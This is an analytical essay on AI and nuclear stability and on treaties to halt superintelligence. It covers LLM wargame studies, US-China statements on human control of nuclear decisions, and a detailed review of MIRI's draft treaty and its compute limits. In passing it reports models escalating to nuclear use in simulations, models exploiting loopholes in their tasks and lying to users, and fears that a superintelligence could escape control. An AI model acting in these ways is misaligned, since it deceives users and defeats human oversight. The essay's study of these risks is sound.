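Even the language a model reasons in can change its advice on a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models one decision in a fictional contest where only their side had nuclear weapons and the victim could not retaliate. A strike guaranteed victory, and the prompt mentioned neither civilians nor morality. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese prompt. Touchent then kept the prompt in English but told the model which language to reason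 in. It launched in 93 percent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 percent when reasoning in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. The set-up rewards a strike by design, so the launch rates predict little about a real crisis, but the experiment shows that a model's advice can depend on a detail commanders are unlikely to check.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play whole crises against each other, each leading a fictional nuclear power. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match. They chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation sometimes randomly replaced a choice with a more violent one, and the opponent couldn't tell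 that this was an accident.

In 95 percent of the games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear signal, threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 made a choice that was already extreme and an accident escalated it to all-out war.

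GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games but in every game with a time limit. Payne concedes that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so he can't fully separate the two influences. The result is still worrying because real nuclear decisions come with deadlines.

Jensen and colleagues found nuclear use in under 2 percent of answers, while Payne found it in 95 percent of games. Part of the gap comes from counting single answers in one study and whole games in the other. Payne's games contained about 31 decisions each, and even a 2 percent chance of nuclear use at every decision would produce it in nearly half of the games. The rest probably comes from the design, since Payne's models were playing to win against opponents that also escalated. Jensen and colleagues asked isolated questions and left out choices such as private signals or talks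 with allies.

Neither study had human players face the same scenarios, so the studies can't show that models are more reckless than people. Developers have since released stronger models. Payne says nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. The experiments give a good reason to distrust a single answer from such a model, but how far an officer would follow that answer is still unknown.

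### Why Fearon expects mutual vulnerability to survive

The other danger concerns the nuclear forces themselves. In his chapter of the Perry World House collection, James Fearon argues that even superintelligence is unlikely to free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. His starting point is that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, as it had to before 1945. That is why North Korea, with a population 7 percent the size of America's and a tiny economy, is fairly safe from invasion.

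Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. AI-driven growth or better drones would not change this. A state could escape the auction only if it could destroy nearly all of its rival's weapons in a first strike or had a near-perfect defence against them.

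A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned. The attacker could not rehearse the whole operation, so even a very capable AI would have no real data for estimating the chance of success. Fearon also draws on Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that combining so many uncertain sensor readings may be beyond any possible computer.

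The defender can also make the task harder. If a state has 50 mobile launchers and 450 decoys that look identical, an attacker with 300 warheads that never miss can hit 300 of the 500 objects, so on average 20 launchers survive. If AI then lets the attacker recognise 80 percent of the decoys, only 140 possible targets are left, and the attacker can destroy them all. For an average of 20 launchers to survive again, the defender needs 2,250 decoys, five times as many, or better ones. Fearon is probably right that such countermeasures exist, but they take time to build, and the rival's AI may improve faster than the defender can produce them.

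A cyberattack on command systems would probably disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. A state that faced a perfect missile shield could deliver its bombs another way. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean, partly out of concern about American missile defences. A state could also smuggle small nuclear weapons into a rival's cities, much as Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia to attack airfields in 2025.

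Fearon's argument excludes the possibility that an AI could control the minds of a country's leaders and officers. He has no answer to that, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the country's five worst problems.

His case is strongest for the United States and Russia, which have large and varied forces, and weaker for a country with a few dozen warheads and no submarines at sea. Several of his remedies are also dangerous. A bomb hidden in a rival's port would be under much looser control than a missile in a silo. He also suggests hiding nuclear weapons in distant orbits, which the Outer Space Treaty forbids.

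### When a false belief is enough

The best reply to Fearon accepts his technical argument but questions his assumptions about how leaders think. In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, warns that a state that expects to lose its deterrent may feel an "imperative to strike first". That state might attack its rival's AI laboratories as well as its rival's missiles.

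The danger is greatest when both sides believe that AI can find most of the other's weapons. Consider a leader who expects to lose 100 units of harm if the enemy strikes first, 80 if he strikes first himself, and nothing if both wait. He should strike first only if he thinks the chance of an imminent attack is above 80 percent. If his advisers convince him, rightly or wrongly, that AI can now find most of the enemy's weapons, his expected loss from striking first might fall to 40, and the threshold would fall to 40 percent. The enemy can make the same calculation, so each side has more reason to expect an attack from the other.

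In the early 1980s the KGB ran a computer model that scored Soviet strength relative to American strength, using some 40,000 pieces of data. The score fell while Moscow's fear of a surprise attack was growing. An American review later concluded that the fear was real, although no attack was coming.

Fearon largely concedes this point. He thinks a planned attack outside a crisis is unlikely, since few leaders would risk their cities on an untested system, but he expects more danger from mutual fear in a severe crisis. He would make retaliation so certain that nobody could doubt it. The disagreement is mostly about whether governments would manage this before the fear took hold, since a claim about AI can spread in a day and a new missile submarine takes years to build.

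### Two understandings between Washington and Beijing

On 16 November 2024, in Peru, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The wording covers the decision itself and does not mention the sensors, software and advice that lead up to it. That is narrower than the Los Angeles Times's description of it as a deal to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

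Even the Peru statement took some effort. At talks in Geneva earlier that year, Chinese officials had dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. He valued the statement mainly as proof that the two countries could agree on something about AI.

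Donald Trump and Xi reached a broader but no more precise agreement when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the two leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that both sides agree "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement.

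Bessent's two versions of the agreement would have very different effects. If humans had to take part in every military decision, navies would have to change the guns that automatically shoot at incoming missiles when a crew has no time to react. The version about major operations would change almost nothing, because no army lets software start a war. The agreement has no text, so nobody can hold either government to it, and Bessent said it would not affect the two countries' competition over AI.

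Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, supports the principle but wants clear rules on which decisions people must make. Without them, he told VOA, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations. He notes that the Chinese army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies. The understanding is still useful because it personally commits Xi to a rule that his generals might otherwise have wanted to relax, and it gives the two countries a reason to negotiate a list of the decisions that people must make.

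### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

States have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention already bans blinding lasers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. Before the convention's review conference in November, seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed starting negotiations.

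Most countries at the UN talks supported a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one, and some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The conference ended on 21 November with a promise to "develop" an instrument over two years. A group of government experts will recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

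The obstacle is that the convention requires consensus, so any country can block a deal, as WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports. In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations. They could write a treaty outside the convention, as supporters of the landmine ban did in 1997, but the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably not join.

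Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would do little to reduce the risk of nuclear war. The convention deals with conventional arms, so it wouldn't cover warning systems or nuclear command. It might restrict an underwater drone that could sink a missile submarine on its own. But a drone that only followed the submarine and reported its position would not be a weapon, even though its reports would be enough to put the submarine at risk.

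### Why nobody can check a promise about command software

If the two governments wrote a clear rule about AI in nuclear command, inspectors would have to examine each country's most secret computers to check it. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security would then be about as severe as it can be.

Even if inspectors had access, engineers could show them one version of a program and install another the next morning. Requiring an officer to press a button proves that a person takes part, but not that he has the time or information to disagree with the machine. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no existing method can verify whether an advanced model would make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Passing one test would prove little, because the models in Jensen and colleagues' study often contradicted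 themselves.

Nuclear powers have made unverifiable promises about software before. In January 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other's countries. Neither side could check whether the other had complied, and either could reload the old targets within minutes. The agreement improved relations somewhat, but military planners couldn't rely on it.

A promise to keep humans in charge of launching nuclear weapons has a better chance of holding. In the earlier formula for cheating, the chance of detection is close to zero, but so is the gain. A leader who gave a machine the power to launch would risk a war he didn't want and give up a decision that most leaders want to keep for themselves. He would gain nothing by doing it even if a rival already had. Most governments would therefore keep human control without any agreement.

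The exception is a state that fears losing its leaders in the first minutes of a war. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which could pass launch authority to a few officers in a bunker if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with Moscow. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law calls for an automatic strike if an attack endangers its command system. A leader who is sure of retaliation has less need to fire at the first warning, but these arrangements also remove the person who might notice a mistake. AI that made leaders easier to find would make such arrangements more attractive.

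Self-interest is a much weaker safeguard for the earlier steps, because an army whose rival analyses data and drafts plans in seconds will want to do the same. Each increase in speed leaves people less time to disagree. An agreement could add the most at these steps, although they are also the hardest for outsiders to observe. The two sides could at least exchange lists of the tasks they won't automate. They might be honest, because neither wants the other's computers to misread an exercise as an attack.

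### Limits on things that satellites can count

Treaties could better protect retaliatory forces by limiting visible equipment instead of AI. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to a few interceptors at fixed sites, so that neither could hope to block a counterattack. Satellites could check compliance with most of these limits. A similar treaty today would work whether a human or an AI aimed the interceptors.

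But the United States left that treaty in 2002 and now plans a national missile shield called Golden Dome. Smaller attacking forces would also help, because even perfect knowledge of where 50 launchers are would be of little use to a state without enough accurate missiles to hit them. However, New START, which limited American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026, and China never accepted such limits.

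Submarines are harder to protect by agreement. Scholars have long suggested sanctuaries where each side's missile submarines could patrol without pursuit. A navy could notice large ships entering a sanctuary but could easily miss small sensors on the seabed. The United States would also be reluctant to stop tracking Chinese submarines because it leads in that skill.

### Measures that do not depend on a rival's word

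A state can reduce both dangers on its own, and most of the measures predate AI.

Survivable forces matter most. Submarines, mobile launchers and decoys force an attacker to search for its targets, and a state with several kinds of weapon is safer than one with a single kind, because a breakthrough against one leaves the others intact. The Perry World House volume relays a suggestion that, if AI made submarines easy to find at sea, large countries could move their missile submarines into lakes such as Superior or Baikal, out of reach of enemy navies. These measures are expensive, and a rival may see the new weapons as preparations to attack. Survivable weapons that threaten cities rather than missile silos are less likely to alarm it.

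Independent warning sensors are cheaper and protect against mistakes. In the earlier example, an alarm from one system had about a 1 percent chance of being real. If a second system with the same error rate also raises the alarm, and its errors are independent of the first's, the chance rises to about 91 percent. In 1979 American officers recognised the false attack within minutes because their satellites and radars showed nothing. AI could undo this safeguard without anyone noticing if one model processes the data from both systems, because a single error can then produce two alarms. Each system therefore needs its own software, preferably from a different developer.

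Isolating command links protects the orders sent over them. Fearon expects that strict separation from outside networks, strong encryption and printed code tables could keep out even a very capable attacker. Isolation has failed before, as Stuxnet showed, so commanders also need several separate ways to send an order. Isolation also has a drawback in a crisis, because a missile programmed in advance to need no signal that an enemy could hijack can't be called back.

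More time to decide may be the best protection against bad advice from a machine. A government can gain that time by planning to retaliate after an attack instead of launching on warning. For the United States, the pressure to launch early comes mainly from about 400 missiles in silos, which an attack could destroy. Its submarines could retaliate days later, so a president could safely ignore a doubtful alarm. Critics reply that an enemy might be tempted to strike the silos if it knew their missiles would not be launched on warning, and that a pledge to wait is no easier to verify than one about software. But a president who makes the change gains time to decide even if the rival doesn't believe it.

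Armed forces can also set rules for any language model that could influence these decisions. They can put each question to several models many times, show the commander how often the answers disagreed, and test the models under deadlines and in every language their staff use. Officers should write down their own judgement before they see the model's answer. These precautions cost little compared with a submarine, but they take minutes, and a government can wait that long only if its forces can survive an attack in the meantime.

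Richer nuclear powers can afford nearly all of this. Pakistan and North Korea have poorer sensors and fewer places to hide weapons, so they will fear an AI-assisted first strike sooner and have more reason to respond by automating retaliation or using their nuclear weapons early. The United States and India could ease that fear by building fewer of the accurate missiles and interceptors that cause it, but they have so far shown little interest in making Pakistan's and North Korea's arsenals safer from attack.

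## What would a treaty against superintelligence forbid?

Under a limit on missiles or interceptors, each state gives up an advantage over its rivals. Advocates of a ban on superintelligence think states would give up much less. If nobody can control such a system, it endangers the state that builds it as well as everyone else. No one has built one yet, so no army depends on one. With present methods, building one would also take enormous numbers of specialised chips, which come from a handful of factories and have to work together in large data centres. If all of this is right, a preventive treaty is better suited to loss of control than to germ weapons, hacking tools or nuclear command software.

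The fullest draft of such a treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation whose leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely.

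### Would every state lose?

Scher and colleagues expect whoever builds a superintelligence to lose control of it, because nobody programs a model's goals directly and researchers can't reliably tell from its weights why it acts as it does. Developers have not managed to stop today's models from exploiting loopholes in their tasks or lying to users, and controlling a machine much smarter than its developers should be harder.

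A leader who was sure of losing control of a superintelligence would have no reason to cheat, so the treaty would hardly need inspectors. But a leader who thought losing control was only possible would have to weigh the odds. Suppose he values an obedient superintelligence at 100 and losing control of one at minus 1,000. On average, he gains by building it if he puts the chance of losing control below about 9 percent. According to Scher and colleagues, many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 percent. With numbers like these, a disagreement of a few percentage points about the risk decides whether a state wants the treaty. The leader's calculation also leaves out the harm to other countries, which would suffer the catastrophe without sharing the benefits of success.

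Dario Amodei of Anthropic is more optimistic than MIRI. On 30 November 2026 he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international deal is probably necessary. Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how soon researchers could learn to control a superintelligence, and no experiment so far can settle the question.

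### An unproven danger and a growing industry

Superintelligence may also be far off, or impossible. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* cites the possibility that it is far off as a reason to loosen even the existing American limits on chip exports. The evidence on the other side is largely opinion, such as a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

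Scher and colleagues argue that no other industry would accept a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and that nuclear regulators guard against dangers hundreds of times less likely. The comparison makes the figure look more certain than it is. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk partly from the failure rates of its pumps and valves, but the 10 percent is a judgement about a machine nobody has built. Still, the case for acting early doesn't depend on an exact figure, since even a 1 percent chance of extinction would justify large sacrifices. Governments that wait for proof may also act too late, because the clearest proof would be a system that had already escaped.

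Armies don't depend on superintelligence yet, but this is much less true of companies. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone made agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting years. Investors made these commitments because they expected models to keep improving. An early treaty usually has the advantage that no industry depends on what it forbids, but most of that advantage is therefore gone.

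The claim about chips is better supported. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician, told the science magazine Nautilus that OpenAI probably needed more than 100,000 chips and four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. But Scher and colleagues concede that a different approach to AI might need far less computing power than today's methods, and that their agreement would not be robust if such an approach succeeded.

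### A definition that no one could test

Article I of the draft forbids states from developing or deploying superintelligence, or from allowing anything that materially advances towards it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No government could safely test a model against this definition, and rival governments would be unlikely to agree on borderline cases.

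The draft avoids the problem by presuming that any unauthorised development that breaks its numerical limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so an accuser has to show only that a training run was too large. This meets the first condition for preventive arms control, a definition that negotiators can write in advance. But the treaty would also forbid much development that is far from superintelligence.

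The draft's definition of AI in general is also broad, and Scher and colleagues admit that it might need narrowing to exclude programs such as spellcheckers. They wanted wording that would still apply if engineers abandoned current methods, because a ban on one method would reward whoever found another.

### Ceilings on training and on clusters

Articles II, IV and V set the main limits:

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
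|---|---|
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Free, with no need to report it |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Developers report it beforehand, hand over code and data for review, and use only approved techniques; American and Chinese inspectors on site must both agree in writing |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, apart from authorised exceptions such as medical technology |
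| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned, with the same exceptions possible |
| Clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips | Allowed only in declared, monitored buildings |

The ceiling of 10²⁴ operations is low. DeepSeek used about three times as many to train V3, and OpenAI used more than ten times as many to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. If the chips that trained Astra were only as fast as H100s and ran at half speed for four months, they performed about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, some 500 times the ceiling. Scher and colleagues say all their thresholds are guesses. They chose a low number because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and because better methods will produce more capable models with the same computation.

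The limit on clusters makes the ceiling enforceable. Sixteen H100s, which are Nvidia chips for AI work, cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. A cluster of that size running at full speed would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. Parties would have 120 days to move every larger cluster into declared buildings that inspectors could reach within 12 hours from an international airport. Article VI would require chip factories to accept monitors or close, and Article VII would let the monitors check what the chips are doing.

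### The research ban

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that better data and algorithms would keep improving models under any fixed cap on computation. By one estimate, the computation needed for a given ability falls by two thirds each year. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well as computation.

Article VIII covers training methods that would greatly raise a general model's ability or cut the computation it needs. It also covers more efficient AI chips, new ways of making them, and training spread over many sites, which would be harder to detect. The coalition could supervise such work or ban it. Research on medical diagnosis, industrial automation and other narrow uses would remain legal.

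Article IX would require each country to have an agency that enforces these rules at home. Scher and colleagues think enforcement is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. They would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. They also cite a centre that gave Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work after the Cold War.

The draft's restrictions on research may be the hardest part for a democracy to accept. Since 1946 American law has treated certain nuclear ideas as secret from the moment someone thinks of them, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this "born secret" doctrine violates freedom of speech. According to *Article VIII*, a commentary on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the court might have done so in 1979, when the government sued The Progressive to stop an article about the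 hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case. AI research would be harder to keep secret than bomb design, because thousands of researchers publish it openly and many ordinary businesses use the results.

### Two governments with a veto

Article III gives power over the treaty to an Executive Council, which would at first consist only of the United States and China. The council approves short-notice inspections, sets the budget and appoints the head of a Coalition Technical Body, which does the daily work. The council acts only by consensus, and either member can veto what the technical body proposes.

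*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had the same ceilings but very different institutions. It would have created an international agency answering to a conference of all parties and a council of 15. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have held seats, with the other ten elected by the parties, and a majority of the council could have ordered an inspection. The newer design reflects which countries lead in AI and lets two governments act quickly when they agree.

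This arrangement works much less well when the two powers disagree. A suspected member could block an inspection of its own data centres. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection of this kind goes ahead unless three quarters of that convention's council vote to stop it. Article XI of the draft also has the Executive Council judge alleged violations, so the accused might be one of the two judges. Article X partly makes up for this by committing both powers to checking on each other with their own intelligence services, though they would do roughly the same without a treaty.

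Under Article XIII, the technical body would test new models in secret to learn whether the ceilings were still low enough, and under Article XIV it could revise them, subject to the council's veto. The body's head could tighten them immediately in an emergency, but only for thirty days unless both powers agreed to the change. If methods keep improving, a fixed ceiling permits more capable models each year, so either power could loosen the treaty by blocking revisions. More fundamental amendments need the consent of the whole council, and a conference would review the agreement every three years.

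### Countries that stay out or leave

Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both the United States and China might last a couple of years without enforcement elsewhere. The draft therefore denies non-members any AI chips or chip-making equipment that they could use to develop superintelligence without supervision. Members may impose sanctions on a country that tries to build it, and Article XII allows them to use force as a last resort. MIRI argues that a coalition that controls the advanced chips, the factories and access to cloud computing could succeed without worldwide membership.

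Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would never accept Taiwan signing the treaty as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest following the precedent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Taiwan observes without being a party. International inspectors visit Taiwan's nuclear plants under an arrangement that includes the United States.

Critics draw their best historical argument from the same nuclear treaty. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* notes that the treaty began with five recognised nuclear powers and that four more countries have since acquired the bomb. The treaty probably still helped, because many countries that could have built weapons did not. But Scher and colleagues say that nobody can be allowed to build a superintelligence even once, and no arms treaty has a record that good. Their proposal has to rely on the scarcity of chips to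 do better.

A member could leave after 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year the coalition could act to ensure that the departing state did not keep the means to build superintelligence, and the state would have to cooperate. But if China or the United States were leaving, it could veto those steps in the council. A smaller country might join, build a chip industry and then withdraw. *Article VI*, another commentary on the book's website, therefore recommends stricter control of chip-making machines than of chips, which last only a few years.

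### Why the draft counts operations instead of abilities

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they limit computation instead because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it, and testing them afterward might be too late. They compare their ceilings with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Governments can measure kilotons or count chips without agreeing on exactly how dangerous each one is.

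The count can miss important improvements because the draft defines training as a change to a model's weights. No ceiling applies if a company makes an existing model more useful by giving it better instructions, better tools or more computing time for each answer.

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits based partly on "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he wants companies to stay below common limits until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. A developer can measure perplexity during training and stop before crossing the limit. More efficient training would not evade the limit, because the model would reach it sooner. But Pachocki gave no figure, and a model that predicts text no better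 than another may still be much better at using tools. Outsiders would also have to test the model itself, whereas they can detect a very large computing cluster from its power supply.

*AI Breakout Time* proposes setting limits by how long a violator would need to build the forbidden system. It draws on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Physicists could calculate that period from the number of centrifuges and the stock of uranium. Nobody has a comparable formula for superintelligence, so the two sides would probably argue about the estimate as much as they would about an AI's abilities.

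### A cap, a prohibition and a chip that cannot train

MIRI's draft had simpler predecessors. In November 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published a treaty with one main provision, a worldwide ban on developing AI with more than an agreed amount of computation. The parties would have negotiated later over an agency to enforce it. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute first posted his essay *Keep the Future Human* in 2023 and has since revised it. It proposes capping training runs at 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times MIRI's ceiling, and limiting how fast a finished system may run. When one model learns from another's output, the computation for both counts toward the cap, which closes a loophole. The gap between the two ceilings shows how little anyone knows about how much computation it takes to make a dangerous system.

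Miotti now leads ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a prohibition. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". ControlAI's 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, called for about 20 years without superintelligence and for separate bans on some precursors, such as AI systems that improve other AI. A prohibition is easier to explain to voters and legislators than a limit on the number of operations used in training. Its drafters would still face MIRI's problem of deciding which training runs it covers.

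More than two dozen researchers in the United States, Britain and Canada proposed a "hardwired pause" in an October 2026 working paper. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Inference-only chips can run a finished model but can't efficiently do the calculations that adjust its weights. Some could have one approved model built permanently into their circuits. Older chips would be monitored until the new ones replaced them, and the pause might last ten years.

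Three of the researchers, Barry Eichengreen, Fithian and Wesley Holliday, argue publicly for a pause in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. They would let scientists use training chips for openly declared work in "scientific preserves" under international control. They concede that the pause might not last without a thorough census of existing chips, and that whoever owned the approved models could become a privileged monopolist.

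| Proposal | What it would forbid | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's compute cap, 2023 | Developing AI with more than an agreed amount of computation | Progress through better methods; how to enforce the cap |
| ControlAI's prohibition | Building superintelligence | How to tell when a developer is getting too close |
| MIRI's draft, 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ operations, unregistered clusters and some research | Use of existing models |
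| Hardwired pause, 2026 | Making chips that can train frontier models, for about ten years | Existing chips until their replacement; research done by approved models |

The hardwired pause would give others more time to respond to a violation than the draft would, because as the old chips disappeared, a government that wanted to break the agreement would first have to make new ones. But engineers who found a dangerous flaw in a model built into a chip might have to replace the chip.

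### What a halt would cost

The draft would stop work on general models that might have helped to develop medicines or materials. Its exceptions for medicine and self-driving cars would reduce this loss, but a specialised model can't always replace a general one, and two governments could each veto any exception. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up useful AI, end the American lead, hurt the industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. The US government might also have to pay for the chips it seized.

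A halt could also slow the safety research it is supposed to make time for. Researchers may learn most about dangerous systems from models that are nearly dangerous, and the ceiling would bar them from training any. Scher and colleagues would rather forgo those lessons than risk a system that escapes. They set no date for lifting the restrictions, but suggest doing so once safety researchers have spent years solving such problems, experts agree on the methods, and a cautious project under worldwide monitoring exists. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* considers a more gradual exit, in which the parties raise the ceiling each time they meet an agreed condition.

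The inspectorate would also hold unusual power. It would know where nearly all the world's AI chips are, see the code and data behind medium-sized projects, and help decide which research is legal, while national agencies kept track of researchers. A government that wanted to silence its critics could misuse much of this. Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative would be worse, because without a treaty perhaps one to ten people might control the first superintelligence. That argument is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence soon. A larger council, as in the earlier version, would reduce the danger of misuse but slow decisions.

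Finally, the treaty would leave existing models in use. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the draft's ceiling, and nobody can take back the ones with open weights. The draft would only prevent large changes to them. If it took effect now, Mythos 5, the model whose biological abilities worried Anthropic, would also stay in use. A halt would not remove that threat, but it would slow its growth, since open-weight developers could not legally train a copy of similar size.

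### What changes when AI does AI research

In November 2025 Scher and colleagues believed that their draft agreement would be "technically sufficient" to prevent superintelligence "if implemented today". The abstract of their conference version, published in July 2026, repeats the sentence. But under the draft, the halt has to come before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe in ordinary use or substantially automate AI development. After that, limits on training would not be enough. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), by three of the draft's four authors, likewise says that governments would then need to focus on how people run models.

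AI systems already do part of AI research, and the condition may not hold much longer. IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 claiming that their companies were close to fully automating AI research. Pachocki warned in November that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027. These people see systems that outsiders can't. They may overrate their own products, but they were asking for restraint, so they had less reason to exaggerate than a sales department would.

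Automation undermines the research ban most directly. The draft relies on only a small number of people being able to do this work. Governments can interview those people, and their colleagues can report them. If a company ran 200,000 copies of a model and each did a twentieth of a skilled researcher's work, together they would do the work of 10,000 researchers. Inspectors could not recruit whistleblowers among the copies, and the copies could use chips that the draft permits to look for more efficient training methods.

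The draft's ceilings would still slow even fully automated research. New methods need experiments, and experiments with more than 10²² operations would require approval and could use only approved techniques. A better method also produces a more capable model only when someone uses it to train one. But every improvement in methods would let anyone cheating do more with a small hidden cluster.

One remedy is to monitor how people use capable models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes software that would scan every request, answer and tool use for signs of forbidden research. Because running a model takes relatively few chips, this would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all the relevant clusters, and it would mean reading the private work of millions of customers. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on MIRI's draft, would still allow unrestricted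 use of existing models on the grounds that they are not catastrophically dangerous, and would monitor their use only if that changed. Inference-only chips would be of limited help, because people could still use an approved model to research algorithms.

The draft as written in 2025 therefore probably no longer meets its own standard, or soon won't. An updated version could still delay superintelligence a good deal if it set rules for using any model that can do advanced AI research, though it would intrude more on privacy than the original. Plan A, an alternative, would need such rules from its first day. Under Plan A as described in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029 but pause only in 2035, when AI had reached the level of top human experts, and start again in 2040.

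A milder measure might give negotiators more time. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies shift computing power from making models more capable to serving customers and safety research, with independent auditors checking the split. They roughly estimate that limiting work on capabilities to 15 percent of computing power, starting in January 2027, would delay a runaway acceleration of AI research by a year. They think that year should be used to negotiate a lasting agreement such as Plan A or MIRI's. This would require much faster negotiations than those on the Biological Weapons Convention.

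## Could cheating on a superintelligence treaty be caught in time?

MIRI's draft treaty sets its limits in operations and chips, so inspectors would at least know what to look for. A government could cheat by misusing chips it had declared or by hiding others. If it expected a decisive advantage from cheating, inspectors would need a very high chance of catching it before the forbidden model existed.

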